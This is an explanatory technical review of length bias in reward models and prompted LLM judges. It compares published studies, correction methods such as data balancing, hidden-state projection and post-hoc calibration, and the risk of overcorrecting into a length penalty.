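Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for amplification by comparing human and reward-model choices on the rewritten pairs described earlier. They measured how much the two answers in each pair differed in the feature under test, such as length, and correlated this difference with people's choices and with those of a reward model trained on the Skywork preference data, which has been used to train many leading open reward models. Averaged over the study's five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the correlation was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for the reward model.

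The researchers suggest that reward models turn subtle patterns in their training data into much stronger preferences. The training data do contain such a pattern for list formatting. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The explanation is less convincing for length, because the researchers name list formatting and jargon, but not length, as features that people tended to prefer in the training data. A preference for long answers could have come from training data that the sample missed, from the language model that the reward model was built on, or from something else that changed when the answers were lengthened.

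Comparing correlations also exaggerates the difference in how much people and models rely on a feature. Human choices vary from person to person, which pulls their correlation with the feature towards zero, while a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. In the toy model, if the answers in each pair are in random order, "is longer" correlates at about 0.31 with the labels and at 1.0 with the model's choices, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. This variation shrinks a correlation but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why the human average is negative.

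The averages also combine five features, so they don't show how strongly the reward model relied on length. They are good evidence that the reward model and people reacted differently to the same rewritten answers, but much weaker evidence about what caused the difference.

### The early findings, and what has changed

Researchers knew before 2023 that chatbots' answers got longer during training on human feedback, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced it mainly to the reward model. In their experiments, training a policy on WebGPT raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

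They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. Against the untrained policy, the resulting answers won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward models. Prompted judges decided these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. But they weren't deciding on length alone, because picking the longest of eight answers gave even longer text on WebGPT and won only 48% of comparisons.

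*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found weaker correlations between length and reward on the HH dialogues, from about 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the underlying language model. The paper describes length as a confounder, tied to both an answer's content and the labellers' preferences, which lets a reward model use it as a shortcut. In one experiment, training a policy on an ordinary reward model made the policy's answers about a third longer.

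The reward models in both studies were built on 2023-era language models of about 7 billion parameters and trained without correction for length. Developers have since started curating preference data to remove the preference for long answers. In the maths test described earlier, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that an older reward model, built on DeBERTa, also favoured long answers. It was no better than chance at telling a correct answer from a wrong one at ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer reward models, trained on curated data, had the opposite bias and gave correct answers lower scores when they were verbose.

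## How can a reward model come to ignore length, or to penalise it?

Developers can try to make a reward model ignore length by changing the training pairs, by training the model to keep length out of its score, or by correcting the scores afterwards. In experiments, most of these methods weaken a preference for long answers. There is much less evidence that any of them makes a model ignore length completely, and some reward models have ended up penalising it.

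### Changing the training pairs

The most direct method is to balance the preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, as *LitBench* did. This can work, but not reliably. When Singhal and colleagues balanced three datasets, two of the resulting reward models slightly favoured short answers and the third still strongly favoured long ones.

Another possibility is to label pairs by correctness. If a program checks which answer is right, a labeller's taste for long answers can't affect the labels, but length could still predict them. The model can learn to penalise length if wrong solutions tend to ramble, or to reward it if they tend to skip steps. It should learn to ignore length only if correct and wrong answers have similar lengths. This whole account is a conjecture based on how the loss works.

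Two answers are more likely to be similar in length if they come from the same language model. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each of a set of grade-school maths problems 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong solution to each. The correct ones averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. Pairs like these contain little information about length, so training on them should barely change the weight a reward model gives it. But training wouldn't set that weight to zero, because any link between length and quality in the underlying language model could survive. The training data would contain no large differences in length to correct it. This explanation is a conjecture too.

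Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a more forceful method, which adds training pairs in which a padded answer always loses. They took pairs from the Skywork preference data and had GPT-4o lengthen only the rejected answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such pairs, four reward models disagreed with the human majority about length 3.4 percentage points less often. Fine-tuning on a combined set of 1,500 pairs, with 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness, lowered the share of test pairs in which the models preferred the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%. It also lowered their scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by about 0.9%.

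Counterfactual pairs reduce the preference for length, although the fall to 45.2% came from training against three biases at once. The models now picked the shorter answer more often than not, but people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of the pairs. By that standard, the models still chose the longer one too often.

The added pairs include no case where the padded answer should be preferred, so they can't teach the model how far to penalise padding. In the same study, adding pairs directed against lists and flattery increased disagreement with people, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. This happened because the models hadn't originally favoured either feature more than people did.

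### Does it help to score each answer alone?

As the previous section explained, a reward model can learn to add a little to the score for every word, even though it scores each answer separately.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the ten Bradley-Terry reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench in August 2024. They took answers that five chatbots had written under normal, concise and verbose instructions, and measured how much each chatbot's win rate varied with the instruction. They also tested the models on 17 pairs designed to expose length bias. Eight of the ten did badly on both tests, and one got all 17 pairs wrong. For six of the ten, the win rates varied more than when GPT-4 judged the answers in pairs.

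There is therefore strong evidence against the conjecture that scoring each answer on its own makes a reward model indifferent to length. Scoring answers separately can rule out only effects that depend on seeing two answers together, such as a decent answer looking thin next to a longer one.

### Keeping length out of the score during training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two outputs has to predict the labels through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With ℓ for the length of an answer, they added a second loss:

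$$\big|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_{\text{length}}, \ell)$$

One way to train a reward model to ignore length is to give it two outputs, one for quality and one for length. One loss pushes the correlation between the quality output and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length output and length towards 1. The length output can then account for the part of the labels that length explains. Another loss keeps the weights of the two output layers at right angles, so that they use different information from the hidden state. After training, the developer discards the length output and scores answers with the quality output alone.

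They trained this model on 22,065 pairs with human labels. Three different measures of the correlation between score and length all ended up within 0.03 of zero, whereas one of them was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The accuracies on the two kinds of pair are less impressive:

| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
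|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two outputs, length output discarded | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The better answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs. The figures therefore imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the corrected model in about 73%. A model can favour longer answers even when its scores have almost no correlation with length, because the training loss uses the correlation over a batch of answers to many prompts, which can hide a preference among answers to the same prompt. The method removes this pooled correlation but leaves much of the preference for longer answers.

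Training policies on the quality output still helped. When eight students compared answers of similar length, they preferred the answers from these policies to answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model.

The loss in *ODIN* removes only a straight-line relation between score and length. To remove a relation of any shape, Zhao and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the reward from length alone. This network produced the curve described earlier, which rises with length and then flattens. They then alternated every eight steps between improving the network and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with the network's predictions. This reduced the length bias, making the reward model more accurate when the better answer was shorter and less accurate when it was longer, with a slight loss of accuracy overall.

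### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per word or character. That number is hard to choose because reward models score on such different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character. With Eurus-RM-7b, this had no measurable effect on how much a chatbot's win rate depended on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. With internlm2-7b-reward, the same penalty made the ranking of chatbots agree much less with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking.

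Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the data set the size of the correction. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, so they adjusted each output i:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

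Each λᵢ was chosen so that the adjusted output had zero rank correlation with the verbosity output on a reference dataset. A small network then reads the prompt, weights each adjusted output, and adds them up.

The correction guarantees that each output has zero correlation with verbosity on the reference data, but the final score can still correlate with it because the weights change from prompt to prompt. The verbosity output also predicts how verbose a rater would find the answer, which isn't the same as its length, so ArmoRM's indifference to length is a conjecture. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, but that gain reflects the whole design.

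Huang and colleagues developed a correction for reward models with a single output. They treat the score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve to the scores and lengths of a large set of answers, giving the most weight at each point to answers of similar length. Then they subtract the estimated bonus from each score. The method requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

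Across 33 reward models, a correction based on a fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the curve was fitted to the same answers used to test it. The correction also raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, which is better evidence that it helps.

The method assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. If longer answers really are better, the curve includes part of their quality, and subtracting the curve removes that part too. In that case, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the curve.

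A second problem is that the curve mixes answers to different prompts. In the invented example with three prompts, the evaluator preferred the shorter answer to each prompt, but answers to the prompts that called for more length scored higher. A straight line fitted to those six answers rises by 0.64 points per hundred words. Subtracting it would strengthen the existing penalty on length, increasing the 500-word travel post's lead over the 700-word one from 0.5 points to 1.8.

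Fein and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the method to 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, four newer reward models ended up with negative within-prompt correlations between length and score, from −0.07 to −0.23. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the same four had positive correlations, from 0.07 to 0.15, possibly because harder problems draw longer answers with lower scores, so the fitted curve falls with length and subtracting it rewards length. For one model, the share of correct answers among those it selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method removes the pooled correlation with length, but not the length preference among answers to the same prompt.

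### Five reward models and the same maths answers

The clearest evidence that a reward model can penalise length comes from the maths test described earlier, in which Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution with a concise and a verbose version of a correct one. For the verbose version, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to expand the correct solution to at least two to three times its length, explaining every step and keeping the same final answer. This raised the average length from 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution higher, before and after Fein and colleagues removed a "length direction" from the model's hidden states.

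| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Before the correction, padding the correct solution raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered that of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which Malik and colleagues trained, fell the most and did little better than guessing when the correct solution was verbose.

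Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the newer models' curated training data. This is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without the curation. The underlying language model also seems to matter. The three Skywork models went through the same training process on different language models, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 13.9 points.

Length may not explain the whole fall either. Only the verbose solutions had been through a rewriter, so the reward models may have been reacting to its style or to mistakes it introduced. In a separate test, the researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem from a smaller language model, without rewriting any of them. For the four newer reward models, the correlation between score and length within each problem was between −0.02 and 0.03. These models may penalise only solutions that are far longer than usual, or padded in a particular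 way.

### Removing the length direction

The correction in the last two columns of the table works inside the reward model. It treats the last token's hidden state as a point in a space with many dimensions. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise correct ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p, which shows how the hidden state typically moves when a solution becomes more verbose. They then removed the part of each hidden state h that lies along this direction:

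$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This is called projecting out the direction. If the final layer calculates the score as w · h, the corrected score is

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The factor w · p is the change in the final layer's score for one step in the verbose direction. The correction lowers the scores of verbose answers when this factor is positive and raises them when it is negative. The same procedure can therefore correct either a preference for long answers or a penalty on them, without anyone having to know in advance which one the model has.

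In the maths test, the correction nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa and the two Skywork-Qwen models, and cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 25 points to 6. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement on verbose solutions was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds of solution, so its success with verbose ones had come from their length.

One direction doesn't always capture everything a model encodes about length. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions by their hidden states, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one direction lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.51 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only to 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

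The correction had mixed effects outside the original test. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. For best-of-64 on AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts. Using it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. Four of the corrected models selected answers with length-controlled win rates above 50% against the original models' selections. The correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections worse, with a win rate of 46%.

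On maths problems, the average share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. So the projection reduces both kinds of length bias, but there is little evidence that it helps newer reward models choose better answers.

### Higher scores for longer answers, despite a penalty

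On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a pooled rank correlation of 0.267 with length. Yet in the maths test, its accuracy fell when the correct solution was verbose. These results are compatible because the correlation also includes the effects of other properties that vary with length.

Suppose that the longer answer is the better one in 75% of pairs. A reward model gives the better answer 2 points more for its quality and takes 0.5 points from the longer answer for its length. On average, the longer answer still comes out ahead:

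$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-2) - 0.5 = 0.5$$

Score and length are positively correlated in this invented case, but if two answers are equally good, the longer one always gets the lower score. Differences between prompts can hide a length penalty in the same way, if answers to prompts that need long answers also tend to score higher.

Removing such a penalty should raise the pooled correlation. Projecting out the length direction raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, though this change was not statistically significant, and significantly raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A developer who judged the correction by how close the correlation came to zero would have rejected it for both models. For DeBERTa, which favoured length, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067.

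### How balancing can create a penalty

Overcorrection means correcting a reward model's preference for long answers so strongly that the model penalises length. This can happen even if the labellers never cared about length. The numbers in the following example are invented.

As before, the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs, but a developer has balanced the data so that it wins exactly half the time. For each pair, q is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if it is worse, and ℓ is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The reward model gives quality a weight of 2 and has to learn a weight w for length, so the chance that the first answer wins is σ(2q + wℓ).

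Now list the longer answer first in every pair, which makes ℓ equal to +1 throughout. The loss is lowest when the average predicted chance of a win for the longer answer matches its actual share of wins:

$$0.75\,\sigma(2 + w) + 0.25\,\sigma(-2 + w) = 0.5$$

The solution is w ≈ −1.36. Because the longer answer is usually better but wins only half the time, the model can fit both facts only by penalising length.

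The penalty is large enough that the longer of two equally good answers now has only a 20% chance of winning. A better answer has a 97% chance if it is shorter than the other and a 65% chance if it is longer. If the quality difference were worth 1 point instead of 2, the model would score the worse answer higher whenever it was shorter.

The result depends on how the developer balances the data, because it requires the longer answer to still be better in 75% of pairs after balancing. Suppose instead that the labellers ignore length, so that the longer answer wins 69% of the original pairs. The developer then randomly deletes pairs that the longer answer won until it wins 50% of those that remain. The longer answer was better in most of the deleted pairs, so the share of pairs in which it is better falls from 75% to 62%. The fitted weight is then −0.80. This penalty is smaller than the earlier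 one, but it arises even though the labels had no length bias.

If the labellers did favour length for its own sake, the same balancing would remove some or all of a real bias. A developer can't tell which case applies from the win rates alone, and needs a separate measure of quality, such as correctness, to find out how often the longer answer is better.

Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a correction that lowers the true quality of a policy's answers without the policy turning to some other bias. One cause they identify is correcting by too much, which a smaller correction can fix. The other is treating a feature as irrelevant when it partly reflects quality, as length does when the extra words add useful detail. A smaller correction generally can't fix this, because it removes the useful part along with the rest. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference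 learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without overcorrecting or shifting it to another feature.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method, one version of which could avoid the problem. The method sorts answers into bins by length and adds a loss that grows when the distribution of a quantity inside the reward model differs between bins. The first version requires the distributions to match across all answers. In the invented example, a model that scored only quality would fail this requirement, because the longer answers are better on average. Equalising the average scores would require a 1-point penalty on the longer answer.

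In the second version, the distributions have to match separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher for being good, as long as they don't, as a group, score higher than short answers with the same label. If the labels track quality closely, a model that scores only quality can meet this condition, but one that penalises length can't. The paper reports that its method reduced length bias. This version may prevent overcorrection, but that is a conjecture from its design, and it would fail if the labellers had preferred long answers for their length.

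## What decides whether a prompted judge favours long answers?

Whether a prompted judge favours long answers seems to depend mostly on which model is judging and what the extra words contain. Given the same prompt and the same answers, some judges prefer the longer version and others don't. Judges released in 2026 tend to penalise repetition, but they still favour longer answers when the extra text may add something. The causes are harder to identify than for a reward model, because a prompted judge has no preference data for the task that researchers could inspect or rebalance. Its length bias could come from its general training, the criteria in its prompt, how the answers are presented, or the reasoning it generates before its verdict.

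### Five judges and the same padded answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges on answers that differed mainly in length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding new facts. The questions covered maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since the extra text was mostly filler, an unbiased judge should declare a tie.

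The length score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1. The last column comes from 25 other pairs, in which Soumik cut a full answer from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer answer was more complete.

| Judge | Length score | Preferred the complete answer to the truncated one |
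|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama's score means it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, while Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.28, so the scores of Claude and GPT-4o can't be distinguished from zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. The gap between Llama and Claude is too large to be chance.

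All five judges nearly always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. For the three judges with positive length scores, this is weak evidence that they favour content, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would do the same. It is stronger evidence for GPT-4o and Claude, which had no clear preference for filler but did favour real content.

According to Soumik, the expansion came out shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 test pairs, so the longer answer in those pairs may not have been the padded one. The scores above go by actual length. The paper still states in some passages that all five judges prefer concise answers. That conclusion came from an earlier version of the analysis, which confused an answer's position with its length, and the corrected figures don't support it.

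The same judges all favoured formatted answers, but to very different degrees. Soumik gave them 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Each pair appeared in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, human raters chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. There were only two human raters, and one was Soumik.

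So Claude did not favour filler but strongly favoured formatting. Because long answers often contain more headings and lists than short ones, a judge that responds only to formatting could appear to have a length bias.

### Judges released in 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report a larger padding test, run in October 2026. They took 500 maths and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. Each question came with two correct answers of similar length, one less clear and coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with relevant but redundant sentences. CALM had padded only the worse answer, but Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one. The table shows the change in the padded answer's share of verdicts, in percentage points.

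| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (older) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding whether it was in the better or the worse answer. The five judges from 2026 penalised it, but the penalty showed only when the better answer was padded. Without padding, they already rejected the worse answer in 94% to 98% of cases, so padding could hardly make it lose more often. A test that pads only the worse answer, as CALM's did, would wrongly suggest that padding doesn't affect these judges.

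The penalty may be fair, since redundant sentences do make an answer a little worse. But the alternative was often an unclear answer. In one pair about the price of a pen, the worse answer ended with "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". Lukassen and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the padded pairs, so there is no human rate to compare with.

Longer answers did much better in a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. The same models then judged the answers without being told who wrote them. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question at once, scored each from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them.

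Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. These figures compare answers to the same question assessed by the same judge, and they control for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In a second task, where the models played the doctor in simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with a rank between 1.66 and 3 places better, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

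This is an association, so it doesn't show that the judges rewarded length itself. A longer medical answer may mention a drug interaction that a shorter one leaves out. Controlling for which model wrote each answer removes the differences in average quality between models, but not the differences between one model's better and worse answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so we don't yet know whether they would favour the longer ones as strongly as the judges did.

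The padding test and the medical study are compatible, because the padding was redundant by design, while the extra words in the medical study could carry information. Hu and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-4, which rejected answers pasted three times in a row but favoured detailed ones.

A third study seems to contradict both. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons to 21 judges, eight of them released in 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They recommend no longer treating length bias as a main concern when validating judges under standard pairwise prompts, but they warn against generalising beyond the one prompt they used.

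That recommendation goes too far. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, and their correlations were between 0.0009 and 0.0035, even though Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answer in the controlled pairs. The MT-Bench answers differed in quality as well as length, so a correlation can't isolate the effect of length. The figures are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge that ignored length would typically show a chance correlation of about 0.014 in either direction, yet 17 of the 21 were below 0.005. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the figures may be this small because combining the two orders cancelled part of the effect.

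### The judge's own training

If the reward model used to train a chat model favoured long answers, the chat model may have learned to write long answers and to favour them when asked to judge. Similarly, a model trained to avoid padding could mark down padded answers when used as a judge.

The differences between judges fit this account. Soumik's five judges had the same prompt and the same pairs, so the prompt alone can't explain why Llama scored +0.44 and Claude −0.12. Lukassen and colleagues also gave three OpenAI models the same instructions. Padding the better answer raised its share of verdicts by 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lowered it by 4 points with GPT-4o and 19 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

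But these models differ in much more than their preference training. A stronger model may be better at noticing that a sentence repeats the previous one. Developers publish too little about their training data for anyone to check which explanation is right.

Qwen3.8-27B allows a closer comparison because two companies have fine-tuned it into typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10 more verdicts per 100 than when it received the same prompt twice. Perplexity Decider changed 2 more and Clef changed 6 more. So models with the same starting point can react differently to padding. The fine-tuning may be the reason, but the two decision models also received their requests in a different format and gave no explanation before the verdict.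 A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same padded pairs before and after its preference training.

Another possibility is that a judge favours answers that resemble its own. In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges ranked them. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced this preference, so Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. If so, a model that writes long answers might also favour long answers from other models.

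The study gives this idea little support. If judges favoured their own answers mainly for their length, a model's preference for its own answers should grow when it writes more than usual. It did in the simulated consultations, but for the single questions the preference shrank by about half a place with each doubling of length.

### Criteria and rubrics that reward more text

Many judging prompts include criteria that take more words to meet. The MT-Bench prompt lists depth and level of detail, and the medical study's rubric includes completeness. A judge that applies such criteria will often favour the longer answer, which isn't a bias if the prompt's author wanted detail.

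A checklist can create a stronger link. Suppose a rubric lists ten points that a good answer might cover, and each paragraph has a 20% chance of covering any given point. An answer with k paragraphs then covers, on average,

$$10\,(1 - 0.8^k)$$

points. That is 3.6 points for two paragraphs, 5.9 for four and 8.3 for eight. The numbers are invented, but any checklist that only adds points works this way. Extra text can raise the score and never lowers it, although each new paragraph adds less than the one before. Repeating a paragraph adds nothing, so such a rubric would reward new material and ignore filler. To make long answers pay for their length, the rubric needs items that subtract points, for example for irrelevant or repeated material.

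The medical study partly tests how much a rubric matters. For 100 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked the judges to rank the answers on overall quality alone. The rankings with and without the rubric agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. If the rubric strongly affected how the judges treated length, the two sets of rankings would probably have differed more. However, the judges may favour completeness without being told to, and the study doesn't report the effect of length without the rubric.

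Soumik also tried a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, this raised four judges' length scores by 0.02 to 0.10 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.08. The largest change amounts to five pairs out of 50, so these differences could easily be chance.

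Small changes to how a rubric is presented can alter a judge's scores even when the criteria stay the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score single answers from 1 to 5. They then listed the descriptions of the five scores in a different order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. This altered between 16% and 52% of the scores for the same answers, depending on the judge, the dataset and the change. The study didn't measure length bias, but its results are a reason not to assume that a length preference found with one rubric will hold with another.

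### Seeing the answers side by side

Pairwise judging may favour long answers more, because a decent short answer can look thin next to a longer one. But padding is also easier to notice beside a concise version of the same answer, so the comparison could instead make the judge favour length less.

To find out, researchers would have to give one judge the same answers both separately and in pairs. None of the studies above did this. Soumik, Lukassen and colleagues, and Norman and colleagues used only pairs. In the medical study, the judges were told to score each answer independently but saw all eight at once.

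Reward models can favour long answers even when they score each answer separately. But they learn this bias from preference data, so we can't infer from it how judging answers separately or together affects a prompted judge.

Scoring answers separately can also make a length preference harder to see, because a prompted judge's ratings are coarse. If a judge slightly favours the longer of two answers but would rate both 8 out of 10, the preference shows up only when it compares them directly.

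Showing the judge each pair in both orders doesn't remove its preference for long answers, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. In Soumik's tests, doing so changed that preference by no more than 0.16, and no method he tried reduced it consistently across judges.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Two findings conflict on whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to length. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a small model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, on questions with checkable answers. They had another model lengthen the wrong answer in each pair. The judge's verdicts were consistent in 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without it.

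Soumik found no such benefit in the padded pairs. The basic prompt already asked for reasons along with the verdict, and a second prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

| Judge | Length score, basic prompt | Length score, step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
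| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

The preference for length rose in four of the five judges. Llama's preference changed by only one pair, but GPT-4o went from neutral to favouring long answers about as strongly as Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

The two tests measure different things. In the Qwen3 test, one answer was wrong, and a judge that finds the mistake can reject that answer at any length. Reasoning made Qwen3 4B much better at this, raising its accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions from 77% to 96% before any padding was added. The gain in consistency also wasn't specific to length. On the same two groups of questions, consistency rose by 9.6 points when the wrong answer was longer and by 8.6 points when the researchers had only added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter.

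Soumik's padded pairs usually contained no mistake to find. A judge told to analyse two equivalent answers step by step must still write something about them, and the longer one offers more material. It may describe the filler as thoroughness and then choose the longer answer. This is a conjecture, but it fits another of his results. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and didn't lower any judge's accuracy. Reasoning therefore seems to help when the answers differ in quality, but it may increase the preference for length when they don't.

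Results from the 2026 judges don't settle whether reasoning affects this bias. In the padding test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used a little hidden reasoning and lost 19 and 11 points on the padded better answer. The other three judges had hidden reasoning switched off and lost between 10 and 18 points. All five also wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so none judged without any reasoning.

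### Does it help to tell the judge to ignore length?

Telling a judge to ignore length is not enough to remove its length bias. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge not to let length influence its evaluation, using the wording of the MT-Bench prompt, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding and the five newer judges still penalised it. The prompt also told the judges to ignore the order of the answers, yet swapping the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond the changes expected by chance. Swapping changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, but they might have less position bias even without the instruction.

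The researchers didn't run the test without the instruction, so these results don't rule out an effect. In a rough comparison across studies, GPT-4o was close to neutral on length both with this prompt and with a minimal one in Soumik's test, so the instruction may have had no length bias to correct. This is weak evidence, because the two studies used different questions and possibly different versions of GPT-4o.

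The instruction could even cause some of the penalty on padding. A judge prompted with a warning about length may overcorrect and mark the longer answer down, much as a reward model can end up penalising length after a correction. Researchers could test this by rerunning the same 500 padded pairs with that one sentence deleted from the prompt. If the instruction contributes to the penalty, the padded answers should win more often without it.

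## Do the two disagree when they score the same answers?

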